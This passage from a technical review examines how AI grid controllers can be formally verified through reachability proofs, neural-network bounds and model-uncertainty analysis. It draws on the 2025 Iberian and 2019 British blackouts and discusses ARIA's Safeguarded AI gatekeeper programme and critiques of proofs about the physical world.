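For the offline proof, Albustami and colleagues combine the grid, its controls, the filter and the disturbance into one set of equations and enclose the resulting trajectories in zonotopes. Their first disturbance class was unusable.

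The higher the relative degree, the more derivatives of the load appear in the filter's formula. The class therefore limits the load's rate of change, the rate of change of that rate, and so on. For the voltage ramp on the two-area system, the largest fourth derivative was about 19,500 per second to the fourth power, with load measured as a fraction of nominal. The ramp reaches this value only briefly. But the class also includes a load that holds it for the full 1.5 seconds, which changes demand by

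19,500 × 1.5⁴ / 24 ≈ 4,100

times its nominal value. When the team sampled loads from this class, the power-flow equations stopped having a solution within one time step.

They replaced the class with a forecast tube, which contains the planned load change plus a small error whose derivatives also have limits. The error allowance was 1%. Two cases then produced a certificate:

| | Two-area, voltage | 39-bus, frequency |
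|---|---|---|
| Load increase | 2% over 0.4 s | 2% over 0.8 s |
| Time covered | 1.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Quantities checked | 4 bus voltages | 10 generator speeds |
| Smallest margin | 0.013 per unit | 0.400 Hz |

No generator deviates from the nominal frequency by more than 0.1 Hz, and the permitted deviation is 0.5 Hz. The proof took about 8 minutes for 125 time steps. In both cases, 50 randomly chosen simulations stayed inside the enclosure, which is a useful check on the software.

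Both certificates cover only mild events over short periods. Neither includes the loss of a generator, and neither covers frequency and voltage together. In the 30 GW example with H = 4 s, the frequency reaches its nadir 3.3 or 4.6 seconds after a loss, depending on the turbines, so a 2.5-second certificate would end before the most dangerous moment. Althoff's calculations avoided this by continuing until the grid was back in its starting set.

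The harder cases in the online tests can't be certified, because the filter lacked the control authority to keep the grid within its limits. Any correct enclosure of the grid's possible states has to include those violations, so more computing time would not help, but stronger equipment or a smaller class of disturbances might.

The theory also assumes smooth equations, so it leaves out deadbands, the points where a valve or exciter reaches a hard limit, and the anti-windup logic that stops a saturated controller from accumulating error. Albustami and colleagues designed their scenarios to avoid these. For a generator trip, they use one set of equations before the event and another after it. They also checked the relative degree only at the operating point and 30 random points near it, not for every state in the enclosure.

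### Covering any command

Computing the enclosure requires an assumption about what the filter will do, and Albustami and colleagues offer two options. In inactive mode, the filter is assumed to add nothing, so the proof models the grid with only its conventional controls. This is exact if the filter would stay idle in every state in the enclosure. In bounded-command mode, the filter may send any command within its allowed range at any time. Since the real command always lies in that range, the enclosure contains everything the filtered grid can do.

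A bounded-command proof covers any AI controller, including one that has not been trained yet, but it uses none of the filter's information about the grid. Suppose the example grid, with a turbine lag of 2 s, starts in balance at 50 Hz, loses 1 GW and has a battery that an AI may charge or discharge at up to 0.1 GW. The worst command is to charge continuously at full power, which lowers the minimum frequency from 49.61 to 49.57 Hz, so the frequency stays above a limit of 49.5 Hz whatever the AI does.

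With a 0.3 GW battery, the proof fails because continuous charging would lower the nadir to 49.49 Hz. A barrier filter with a = 0.5 would instead limit the charging immediately and then make the battery discharge briefly at up to 0.1 GW, giving a nadir of 49.56 Hz. The filtered grid is safe, but the proof can't show this because it allows any command in the filter's output range, rather than only those the filter would send.

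So a certificate in either mode provides little information about the filter's corrections. Inactive mode assumes the filter makes none, and bounded-command mode would give the same certificate for a device that only kept commands within their range. Albustami and colleagues don't state which mode they used for each of their two certificates.

One way to account for the filter's effect is to compute bounds on its actual response. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) replaces the filter's optimisation problem with a neural network that imitates it, encloses the trajectories of that simpler system in boxes, and widens the boxes to allow for the difference between the network and the filter. This avoids solving the optimisation problem repeatedly, and the enclosure can be much narrower than one that allows for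 every command. But the filter's response depends on the nominal command, so the proof applies only to a particular controller and has to be repeated after the AI is retrained.

A compromise would be to include every command that the filter's inequality allows in the current state. At 49.7 Hz after a 1 GW loss with no turbine response, for example, the enclosure would contain only discharges of 0.52 GW or more. The proof would still cover any AI, but it would require software that keeps track of which commands each state allows, information that boxes discard.

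### How large a grid can be

The obstacle for Albustami and colleagues comes before the enclosure, when their software derives symbolic formulas for how the network variables respond to the machines. This takes seconds for the two-area system, which has about 60 network and control variables, and minutes for the 39-bus system, which has about 170. It did not finish in practical time for a 140-bus model of the northeastern United States and nearby Canada, which has about 600. The team suggests using the sparsity of the network, since each bus connects to only a few others, dividing the grid into parts, or supervising only quantities with a lower relative degree.

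Linear models can be far larger. In the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for verification software, one linear test problem models a vibrating beam with 200 to 2,000 state variables (Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP25 Linear Dynamics*). A designer may therefore have to choose between a large linear model, which leaves out what happens in a severe disturbance, and a smaller nonlinear one.

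Modeling inverters in more detail makes the problem even harder. *Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation* (2026) describes reachability analysis on detailed electromagnetic models as computationally prohibitive. Its method therefore computes reachable sets on a simpler model, with swing equations, delayed governors and linear line flows, and tests the results against simulations of the detailed model. These tests again cover only selected cases, so the method's proofs apply only to the simpler model.

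### Verifying the neural network itself

Without a command filter, proving the system safe requires showing what the neural network itself can output. Verification software computes bounds on the network's outputs for a given range of inputs.

Consider a small network that sets a battery's discharge u, in GW, from the drop in frequency x, in hertz:

u = 2·max(x, 0) − 1.5·max(x − 0.1, 0)

For a drop between 0.2 and 0.4 Hz, the output lies between 0.25 and 0.35 GW. Interval bound propagation, the fastest method, computes a range for each part separately. The first term lies between 0.4 and 0.8, the second subtracts between 0.15 and 0.45, and the computed output range is −0.05 to 0.65 GW. Under these bounds the battery could charge, which it never does. The lower bound combines the smallest first term with the largest second term, which cannot occur together because both depend on the same frequency.

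A family of methods called CROWN gives tighter bounds by keeping each part as a linear function of the input. Throughout this range both parts are straight lines, so they combine into u = 0.5x + 0.15, which gives the exact answer. If the input range includes a threshold, such as x = 0.1, the method has to enclose the bend between two lines, which loosens the bounds. The software can then split the range at the bend and examine each side separately. An exact calculation may have to consider every combination of sides, and 50 bends inside the input range can produce about 10¹⁵ combinations.

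*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) examines networks that choose plant outputs. Exact verification methods are typically restricted to moderately sized networks, linear constraints and checks after training. The paper instead uses CROWN bounds during training, so that the network learns to reduce its worst-case violation as well as its average one. If the bound is within the operating limit, every output for the stated inputs is safe. Otherwise, the bound gives the largest violation that can occur, which may still be useful to an operator.

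The faster method can handle large dispatch problems. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) writes the dispatch equations, including flows after equipment failures, in a form that neural-network verifiers can accept, and bounds them for a range of cases from a US grid-optimisation competition. The software can therefore process grid-scale equations, though the bounds are looser. The result gives little evidence about how large a neural controller the software can verify, because the paper bounds the dispatch problem itself.

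Stability proofs are still limited to smaller grids. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) trains a network to serve as an energy function, a relative of the Lyapunov function, for grids with different layouts. It verifies the result rigorously for small grids but only by sampling for medium-sized ones, because rigorous verification would take too much computation. The paper argues that success in both tests makes the guarantee for medium-sized grids almost certain. This is a reasonable expectation because the same network rules apply to every grid, but it has not been proven.

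A controller in operation is harder to verify than a single dispatch decision, because its output changes the grid and the grid then changes its input. The reachability calculation therefore has to include the verifier's output range at every step. In the example grid, the loose range of 0.7 GW would widen the reachable set by about 0.15 Hz in the first second, and the exact range of 0.1 GW would widen it by about 0.02 Hz. Tight bounds on the network's output matter more when the proof has to cover a longer period.

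Researchers are developing software for this combined problem. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on applying a leading verifier to control systems. In their report on the neural-network category of ARCH-COMP 2025, Manzanas Lopez and Althoff list five participating tools and note only slight improvements in computing time over the previous year. They single out two test problems, a pendulum and the control of a body's orientation, both far smaller than a grid with a neural controller at every inverter.

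## How well the grid's equations are known

A proof that command filtering keeps a grid's frequency within limits is about the equations that model the grid. Whether it holds for the grid itself depends on values that someone has to measure, look up or guess, and on effects the equations leave out.

### What a proof takes as known

*New Safety Feedback Control Design to Guarantee Adequate Frequency Performance in Microgrids*, by Taousser, Morovati and colleagues, describes a typical example, a wind-turbine controller that keeps the speed of a diesel generator within limits on a small, separate grid. The design assumes that the generator's inertia, its droop, the time constants of its engine and governor, and the initial steady state are all known. It also assumes that the disturbance has finite energy, meaning that the square of the power imbalance, added up over all time, is finite. This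 assumption allows for a fault that eventually clears, but not for the permanent loss of a plant.

A proof for a large grid requires the same kinds of information about hundreds of machines and about the combined effect of millions of customers.

| Taken as known | Usual source | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Sum over the large machines that are running | Leaves out motors and small generators, and changes whenever a plant starts or stops |
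| Load response | Estimates from past disturbances | Varies with the season, the hour and the equipment in use |
| Governors | Plant tests and registered settings | Some units have no reserve left or respond late |
| Inverter software | A model from the manufacturer, or a generic one | The installed version or its settings differ from the model |
| Protection settings | Databases filled in by plant owners | Entries are missing, out of date or wrong |
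| State of the network | Measurements fitted to a network model | Small plants and some switch positions are invisible |

In the 30 GW example, with H = 4 s, a turbine lag of 5 s and no filter, the model predicts a nadir of 49.43 Hz after a 1 GW loss. To show how much such errors matter, the next table gives the nadir if the real grid differs from that model.

| Difference from the model | Nadir |
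|---|---|
| None | 49.43 Hz |
| 20% less inertia | 49.37 Hz |
| 100 MW of small generators trip with the plant | 49.37 Hz |
| A quarter of the droop response is missing | 49.33 Hz |
| All three | 49.18 Hz |

Together, the three errors lower the nadir by about a tenth more than the sum of their separate effects. An engineer who tests them one at a time would therefore underestimate their combined effect, which here takes the frequency below the British limit of 49.2 Hz.

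Assumptions about load response can err in the other direction, making the grid look safer than it is. Motors connected directly to the grid slow down as the frequency falls and draw less power. If demand in the example falls by 1% for each 1% drop in frequency, the nadir rises from 49.43 to 49.55 Hz. A proof that assumes this effect shows that the frequency stays above the 49.5 Hz limit. If electronic drives that draw constant power have replaced the motors, the real frequency falls below it.

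Inverter software poses a different problem because manufacturers treat their control code as a trade secret. They often supply it as a sealed program, which an engineer can run in a simulation but can't read. Reachability analysis needs equations, or at least bounds on the response, so a sealed program isn't enough for a proof. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, replace an unknown controller with an envelope, a range that contains its possible responses, taken from measurements or from what the grid code requires. An envelope based on the grid code is reliable only if the plant complies with that code.

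### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The collapse in Spain and Portugal started with rising voltage. According to Digital Substation, a trade site, Spain lost 25.6 GW of demand and Portugal lost 5.9 GW, together about the size of the example grid. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a 49-member expert panel to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel published the facts in October 2025 and its analysis of the causes in March 2026.

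In the half hour before the collapse, operators damped two episodes of oscillation by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raises voltage. From 12:32:00, large renewable plants in Spain reduced their output by about 500 MW. They ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed, which had been holding the voltage down, fell in proportion. For a power factor of 0.98, Albustami and Taha's formula gives a drop of about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (Mvar).

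ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a press briefing on the findings, gives the times of the disconnections. At 12:32:57, an overvoltage near Granada disconnected plants supplying 355 MW. They had been absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power, and losing that absorption raised the voltage further. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW in several provinces a second later. At 12:33:19, the frequency was falling and the peninsula was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe. Two seconds later, the AC lines to France opened. EPRI (2025), an American power-industry research institute, puts the frequency by then at 48 Hz.

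A proof of frequency bounds would not have applied in Spain, because it assumes that the loss of a generator is an outside event of limited size. Each loss there helped cause the next through its effect on voltage, which the swing equation leaves out. The equation for average frequency also assumes that all machines stay synchronized, which they did not do in Spain.

For more than a minute while the voltage rose, a correct frequency filter would have had little to correct. More power afterwards would probably not have saved the grid either. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2026) quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have prevented the loss of synchronism. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator and so an interested party, also maintains that inertia was not the cause and that it was above the level ENTSO-E recommends.

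Supporting frequency can make an overvoltage worse. The automatic load-shedding schemes in both countries worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. In a simulation by Albustami and Taha, shedding 6.6 GW of load unloaded the network, and the voltage at the plants rose to 1.31 per unit. All the remaining renewable plants in the affected area then tripped. A battery that discharges to support frequency can unload lines, so its filter would need voltage constraints as well.

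A voltage filter would have had a better chance of preventing the cascade, provided it controlled fast equipment. According to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the final report, the panel's simulations showed that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade. In Albustami and Taha's simulation, no renewable plant tripped when all of them adjusted their reactive power in response to the voltage. A filter could not have relied on Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because operators switched them by hand and the panel judged manual control too slow for the final 38 seconds.

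### What a voltage proof would have needed to know

Even with fast equipment, a voltage filter could have checked the wrong voltage. Just before the Granada trip, the transmission voltage was 417.9 kV, below the 420 kV limit used in most of Europe, but the relay measured the 220 kV side of a transformer. As fractions of nominal, the voltages on the two sides differ by the transformer's tap setting. With a tap ratio of 0.95, for example, 417.9 kV on the 400 kV side (1.045 per unit) becomes about 1.10 per unit on the 220 kV side, ignoring the voltage drop inside the transformer. A relay set at 1.10 would then be about to trip even though the transmission voltage was within its limit.

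The settings themselves were often wrong. According to Power Magazine, the panel found overvoltage relays set below the required limits, and some that tripped without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Several large conventional plants matched their reference for reactive power less than 75% of the time, although Albustami and Taha note that the panel didn't decide whether this broke the rules. Operators could see little of what rooftop solar systems were doing. Some of these systems tripped as the voltage rose, which contributed to a 317 MW increase in the demand seen from the transmission grid.

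Investigators could not fully reproduce the event afterwards either. The voltage at Granada rose by 16 to 17 kV in about a minute, but the panel's static models account for only 3 to 4 kV. The panel also had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distribution operators and generating companies, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems.

Albustami and Taha used a dynamic model of a synthetic 2,000-bus network. The network does not represent Spain, but it contains plants of the same sizes as the first ones lost there. In their first version, none of 57 simulations led to load shedding or separation from the rest of the grid. They then changed the model to resemble conditions described in the official report, including more renewable plants, fewer synchronous machines, weaker links to the outside and a surplus of reactive power. The same kind of event now caused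 a collapse, with separation 4.1 seconds after the first trip. But the first trip came after 15 seconds, compared with 57 seconds in Spain, and at a different plant.

This supports the explanation of how the cascade spread. It is weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the collapse, because the team chose the changes after the event. An engineer who had verified only the first version would have had a correct result about a model that did not match the real grid.

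The team also measured how much a safety certificate depends on knowing the relay voltage. Their method certifies an event, such as a plant trip, if no other plant's overvoltage relay can start to act within one second of it. They tested 185 events on four standard networks.

| Knowledge of the voltage at the relay | Events certified as safe |
|---|---|
| Exact | 122 |
| Measured to within 0.002 per unit | 110 |
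| Calculated from transmission voltage, known tap and measured plant power | 61 |
| The same without the plant's power | 0 |

Uncertainty about the relay's threshold is equally harmful. On three of the networks, an uncertainty of 0.01 per unit (4 kV on a 400 kV line) removes all but one of the 93 certificates. A 30% uncertainty in the effect of each plant trip removes only six. An operator who wants such a guarantee should therefore check relay settings and transformer taps before refining estimates of each trip's effect.

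No certified event caused a trip in the detailed simulations. But the method and the simulations use the same models, and Albustami and Taha list a comparison with field measurements as future work.

### Britain, 9 August 2019

The British event was a frequency problem from the start. Lightning struck a transmission line, and within seconds the Hornsea offshore wind farm lost most of its output, a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant tripped, and relays disconnected small generators. More units at Little Barford then tripped. The system operator's investigation put the total loss at about 1.9 GW, while reserves covered a loss of 1 GW. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, the level at which load shedding starts. UKERC reports that more than a million customers were disconnected for nearly an hour.

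The swing equation applies to this event. The failure lay in the disturbance class, which covered the loss of only one large unit, while a single lightning strike started several losses. Inverter software also contributed, because the wind farm's controls became unstable when the voltage dipped. The owner later changed the software.

A correct filter with 1 GW of battery power would have delayed load shedding but could not have replaced the lost 1.9 GW. In the example grid with H = 4 s and no other response, the remaining 0.9 GW shortfall would lower the frequency by 0.19 Hz per second. A fast battery might have kept some small generators connected, since part of their protection reacts to RoCoF averaged over a short time. On control authority, UKERC also concludes that operators should check more closely whether companies deliver the services they have sold.

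### Southern California, 16 August 2016

During the Blue Cut wildfire, a short circuit on a 500 kV line caused solar plants in southern California to stop supplying nearly 1,200 MW, although none of them had lost its connection to the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, traced about 700 MW of the loss to inverters that tripped because they measured a frequency below 57 Hz when the true frequency was close to 60 Hz. Most of the other inverters that stopped did so because the voltage was low.

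A short circuit can shift the phase of the voltage within a fraction of a cycle, and an inverter that calculates frequency from the phase can wrongly register the shift as a change in frequency. If the inverter measures over a single cycle (a sixtieth of a second), a shift of 20 degrees, or one eighteenth of a cycle, looks like a drop of 3.3 Hz, from 60 to 56.7 Hz.

This breaks an assumption common to frequency filters. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, for example, assume in their design model that inverters stay synchronised and that the loop measuring frequency is stable and fast. A filter could not have overridden the solar inverters' own protection, and a battery filter using the same frequency calculation could have reacted to a frequency drop that did not exist. The remedy was simpler than a filter, as inverters now wait longer before they trip on frequency, so a false reading has time to pass.

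Large electronic loads can disconnect just as unexpectedly. In July 2024, repeated faults on one line in Virginia caused data centres to switch about 1,500 MW of demand to their backup supplies. In the example grid with a 5-second turbine lag, losing that much demand would raise the frequency to about 50.86 Hz, above the 50.5 Hz limit, and a proof that covers only lost generation would not rule this out.

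Regulators have concluded that models of inverter-based plants are not reliable enough. In October 2023, the US federal energy regulator ordered NERC to write standards on the data, models, studies and performance of such plants. In May 2025, NERC issued a highest-level alert about their performance and modelling. The European panel's findings on protection settings in Spain support the same conclusion. The model supplied when a plant connects describes the plant as designed, so someone has to check that it matches the equipment after commissioning and after every software update.

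### Turning measurements into an error bound

A designer can use the δ/a margin to work out how much room to leave for a given model error, but not how large the error is. Several methods can bound the error from data, and they give different kinds of guarantee.

A worst-case bound is calculated from limits on each source of error. Suppose the example grid loses exactly 1 GW and its operator measures an initial RoCoF of −0.21 Hz per second, with an error of at most 0.02 Hz per second. The true RoCoF is between −0.23 and −0.19 Hz per second, so H must be between 3.6 and 4.4 s. A proof that covers every value in this range needs no probabilities. It fails if the measurement error exceeds 0.02 Hz per second, or if the inertia has changed since the event.

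Online parameter estimation repeats the calculation as new data arrive, so it can track a changing grid, but the estimate improves only when the grid is disturbed. An ordinary imbalance of 50 MW changes frequency by about 0.01 Hz per second, half the measurement error, so a single reading provides almost no information about H. The estimate is therefore least certain after a long quiet period, when many plants may have started or stopped. Averaging over many small imbalances helps if H stays constant over that period. Proofs that such an estimate converges usually require the data to keep varying enough.

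A Gaussian-process model, like the one in *AdapSafe*, learns how the error depends on the state of the grid. If it predicts that the filter underestimates the shortfall by 0.05 GW, with a standard deviation of 0.04 GW, a designer who allows for three standard deviations must cover an error of 0.17 GW. The guarantee is probabilistic and depends on an assumption about how smoothly the error varies between measured states. A relay that disconnects 100 MW at a particular voltage makes the error jump, so the bound can fail just beyond that voltage even if the model fitted every earlier measurement well.

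Scenario sampling does not need smoothness. The designer collects errors from N independent events and chooses a margin that would have covered them all. With 299 events, the designer can be 95% confident that the next event has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the margin. Adjusting more parameters requires more data, because a flexible design can fit the sample too closely. With two parameters, the standard result for convex problems requires 473 events for the same guarantee. These guarantees cover only events drawn from the same source as the sample.

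Conformal prediction uses the sizes of a model's past errors to bound its next one. With 99 past events, the fifth-largest error is a 95% bound and the largest is a 99% bound. A 99.9% bound requires at least 999 events. The method works with any model, including a neural network, as long as the past events and the new one are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A grid that gains inverters every month violates this condition.

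The percentage is also an average over all events. If storms make up 5% of events, a 95% bound can hold in all calm weather and fail in every storm, when the filter is most needed.

For all the sampling methods, the designer has to decide what counts as one event. If a filter updates 20 times a second and has a 95% bound on the error at each update, the error can be expected to exceed the bound once a second on average. The largest error during a whole disturbance is a better unit, but it leaves far fewer data points.

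### How many trials a small failure rate needs

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, it passes N trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

For small p this gives p ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For *AdapSafe*'s 50 tests, the result is the 6% mentioned earlier. A bound of one in a million requires about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails.

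Real disturbances are too rare for this. If a grid has ten large losses a year and its filter handles all of them for ten years, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3% per loss, which still allows a failure about every three years. NESO estimated that, given some extra reserve, the British frequency would fall below 49.2 Hz once in 23 years. Confirming from experience alone that the rate is no higher would take 69 years without such an event.

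Disturbances also depend on each other. Suppose a designer runs 1,000 simulations, 50 for each of 20 days of recorded weather and demand. If all of them pass, the formula gives a bound of 0.3%. But simulations of the same day share the same weather and demand, so their outcomes may be correlated. If the correlation is 0.2, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 93 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 3%. If the day fully determines the outcome, the runs are equivalent to only 20 trials, and the bound is 14%.

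Dependence also makes combined losses more likely. Suppose two plants each trip in one hour out of 10,000. If the trips are independent, both plants trip in the same hour once in 100 million hours. If one trip in a hundred has a cause that trips both plants, such as lightning or a shared software fault, they trip together about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often.

Old evidence becomes less relevant as a grid changes. ENTSO-E calls the Iberian blackout the first of its kind on the European system. Twenty years without such a blackout would have given an upper bound of 0.15 a year, or about one every seven years. That bound assumes a constant risk, but voltage control, solar capacity and line loading had all changed over that time.

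A simulator can run 3 million trials, but if its model has the wrong relay setting, every trial has the same error. With that much computing available, it therefore makes sense to vary the uncertain settings as well as the disturbances, and to search for combinations that cause failures.

### Monitoring the assumptions

The proof shows that the grid is safe if the model error stays below δ. The only evidence for that condition comes from past measurements, which cannot guarantee that the error will stay below δ in future. Choosing a larger δ makes the assumption more plausible but does not prove it. A sceptic can fairly object that the proof only replaces uncertainty about the frequency with uncertainty about the error bound.

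A bound on the model's error is easier to check than the claim that the grid's frequency will never cross its limit. Only severe disturbances test that claim directly, whereas many model errors show up in ordinary operation. For example, a meter can show within a fraction of a second that a battery ordered to supply 0.5 GW is supplying only 0.4 GW. If the measured error exceeds the bound the proof assumes, the guarantee no longer applies, and control can switch to a simpler mode before the frequency reaches its limit.

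Some errors, such as a wrong value for inertia, are harder to detect. Suppose the monitor checks inertia by comparing RoCoF just before and after a step in battery power. A step of 0.1 GW should change RoCoF by 0.021 Hz per second if H is 4 s and by 0.026 if H is 3.2 s. That difference of 0.005 is far smaller than a measurement error of 0.02. A step of 0.5 GW gives changes of 0.104 and 0.130, which the monitor can barely distinguish. It would therefore often detect the wrong inertia only after a large disturbance had begun.

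By then there is little time left. If the fallback relies on the battery described earlier, with its ramp limit of 0.5 GW per second, it has to start while the frequency is still above 49.71 Hz. After a 1 GW loss, the frequency falls to that level in 1.4 seconds if nothing else responds. The system has to detect the error, decide to switch and start the fallback within that time. Designers therefore need to prove that the fallback works from every state in which it might take over, including states affected by the error that triggered it.

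A monitor can also be too sensitive. If measurement noise crosses the alarm threshold once in 1,000 readings and the monitor takes 20 readings a second, it raises a false alarm every 50 seconds on average. Requiring several high readings in a row reduces false alarms but uses up part of the 1.4 seconds.

Suitable fallback modes include ordinary droop, a fixed discharge below a set frequency, and manual control for slower commands. They need less information about the grid than a barrier filter does, but they still need enough power and rest on assumptions. A fallback should not depend on the assumption whose failure activates it. The load-shedding schemes in Spain and Portugal were similar fallbacks, but Power Magazine reports that their designers had mainly considered generation shortfalls, so an overvoltage defeated both the normal controls and the load shedding.

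Slower monitoring can prevent a grid from starting the day in a dangerous state. EPRI notes that the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled for the day of the Iberian blackout was the lowest of 2025, and that nobody had replaced a generator declared unavailable the night before. The Spanish operator checked the reactive power of conventional plants only afterwards, to calculate payments. Both shortfalls were measurable in advance, and an operator relying on a proof of voltage safety could have suspended its use because of them. The panel now recommends showing reactive power margins in real time and checking the cause of every unexpected generator trip, even a harmless one.

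A wrong relay setting remains hidden until the voltage or frequency reaches it, so monitoring in normal operation won't find it and the owner has to test the relay. Until then, the proof can include the plant among those that may trip, as Albustami and Taha's method does with plants it marks as having insufficient data. This makes the disturbance class larger and the guarantee harder to obtain, which is reasonable when the setting is unknown.

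## What a guarantee must show before operators rely on it

An operator who installs a grid controller often doesn't know which inertia values, relay settings and disturbances the engineers assumed when they proved it safe. The operator has to decide from the supplier's evidence whether to rely on it. AI safety researchers have proposed a general form for such evidence, and a British research agency chose energy networks as one of its test cases.

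### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone can't justify high confidence in an AI system that runs critical equipment. It proposes three components for such systems. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces auditable evidence that, according to the model, the system meets the specification. That evidence can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges to such a limit as computing time grows.

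For frequency control, the swing equation is the world model, the permitted band is the specification and a reachability program is the verifier. Under the proposal, the model should also cover every effect relevant to the specification, overestimating each where possible, and the specification should express the risk that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. Britain comes close to meeting the second condition for frequency, since NESO has to publish its policy on which losses to cover and get Ofgem's approval.

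Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they succeeded. By their definitions, the grid work would rank roughly like this:

| Component and scale | Example from the grid | Level |
|---|---|---|
| World model, 0 to 5 | Frequency equations that experts wrote and can inspect | 3 |
| Specification, 0 to 7 | A fixed frequency band | 3 |
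| Verifier, 0 to 10 | Randomly chosen test cases | 3 |
| Verifier, 0 to 10 | A reachable set that stays inside the band | 9 |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" classes a verifier as strong from level 8 upwards. It rates world models on a separate scale, so a level 9 proof can rest on a world model that leaves out the cause of the next blackout. A world model reaches level 4 only with a proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.

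If a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each time step, a property proved for the model over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. A filter that updates 20 times a second takes 1,728,000 steps a day. Even if ε is one in a million, this guarantees only an 18% chance of a day without a violation. The real chance may be far higher, because most model errors do no harm, but the proof can't show that.

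Over five minutes, the same rule guarantees 99.4%. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited time and moving to a safe mode if it fails the next check. This makes each proof easier, but 288 five-minute approvals still give the same 18% guarantee for the day unless the checks also catch errors in the model. The rule doesn't fit errors that are present from the first step, such as a wrong relay setting. For these, the relevant figure is the probability that any setting is wrong.

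### Grid balancing in ARIA's programme

Dalrymple applied these ideas as the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its central idea was a "gatekeeper", which ARIA described as an AI system that assesses and reduces the risks of other AI agents. On a grid, the gatekeeper would filter commands, and AI would also help build the grid model and find the proofs. In one of the funding calls archived in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA sought teams to build gatekeeper products for uses such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

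Two of the resulting projects, SAGEflex at Oxford and SAINTES at Exeter, concerned the grid. SAGEflex covers electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries, which Britain expects to connect by the million over the next decade. Small changes in their use could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants, but a central computer can't feasibly dispatch that many devices. The Oxford team therefore uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn to act together. Project lead Thomas Morstyn, in the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, calls the lack of rigorous safeguards the fundamental gap for industry adoption.

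The SAGEflex project set out to write safety specifications, build test problems of increasing difficulty, and extend its software to work with ARIA's gatekeeper. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two key outputs, both from 2026. One is a learning method that coordinates large numbers of devices while accounting for network limits and uncertainty. The other uses reinforcement learning to cap the power of processors in AI data centres, so that the centres can provide primary frequency response. Both are control methods, and the lab doesn't describe either as a formal proof or a working gatekeeper.

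ARIA has since redirected its funding. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he stopped the programme's planned £18 million of spending on specialised machine learning because each of the latest general-purpose models had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency then dropped its planned second call for applications in physical systems but let existing projects run to completion. Eight cybersecurity projects are now receiving £22 million.

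Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. The £18 million goes to open-source tools for modelling and proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers "less likely" than before. Grid balancing remains a possible use, but cybersecurity comes first.

ARIA does not list a failure of grid guarantees among its reasons for the redirection, so the redirection is weak evidence against them. It does leave the programme without its planned next stage for testing a gatekeeper on a grid. The cybersecurity work could still help grid operators. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections that once ran over dedicated wires and now use the internet, including connections in power grids. The firewall could stop an attacker from altering a frequency reading on its way to a filter,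 but it would still pass on a reading from a frozen sensor.

### The case against proofs about the physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal verification won't provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. He reasons that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers who verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars proved that the program was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing or about transistor failures in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, which leaves 80% outside the scope of such a proof. At best, he expects guarantees about rough approximations of a physical system over short periods.

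That describes the existing grid certificates rather well, since the two by Albustami and colleagues cover no more than 2.5 seconds. Dickson also argues that proofs about physical systems would be so valuable that examples would already exist if they were practical. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by one of the proposal's co-authors, cites useful applications in aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles. For grids, Dickson's argument is stronger so far, because the proofs described in earlier sections all concern simulated networks.

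*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* agrees that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact, as long as it includes everything the real system might do. In the 30 GW example with a turbine lag of 5 seconds, the model can leave open how many small generators, up to 100 MW, trip along with a 1 GW plant. We can still prove that the frequency stays at or above 49.37 Hz without knowing the generators' relay settings. But whoever builds the model has to think of including those generators.

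Dickson also objects that the world is too complex to model and too hard to measure. His examples come mostly from biology. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Predicting the effects of a new virus might require simulating a human body with 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need detailed measurements of the body at the start.

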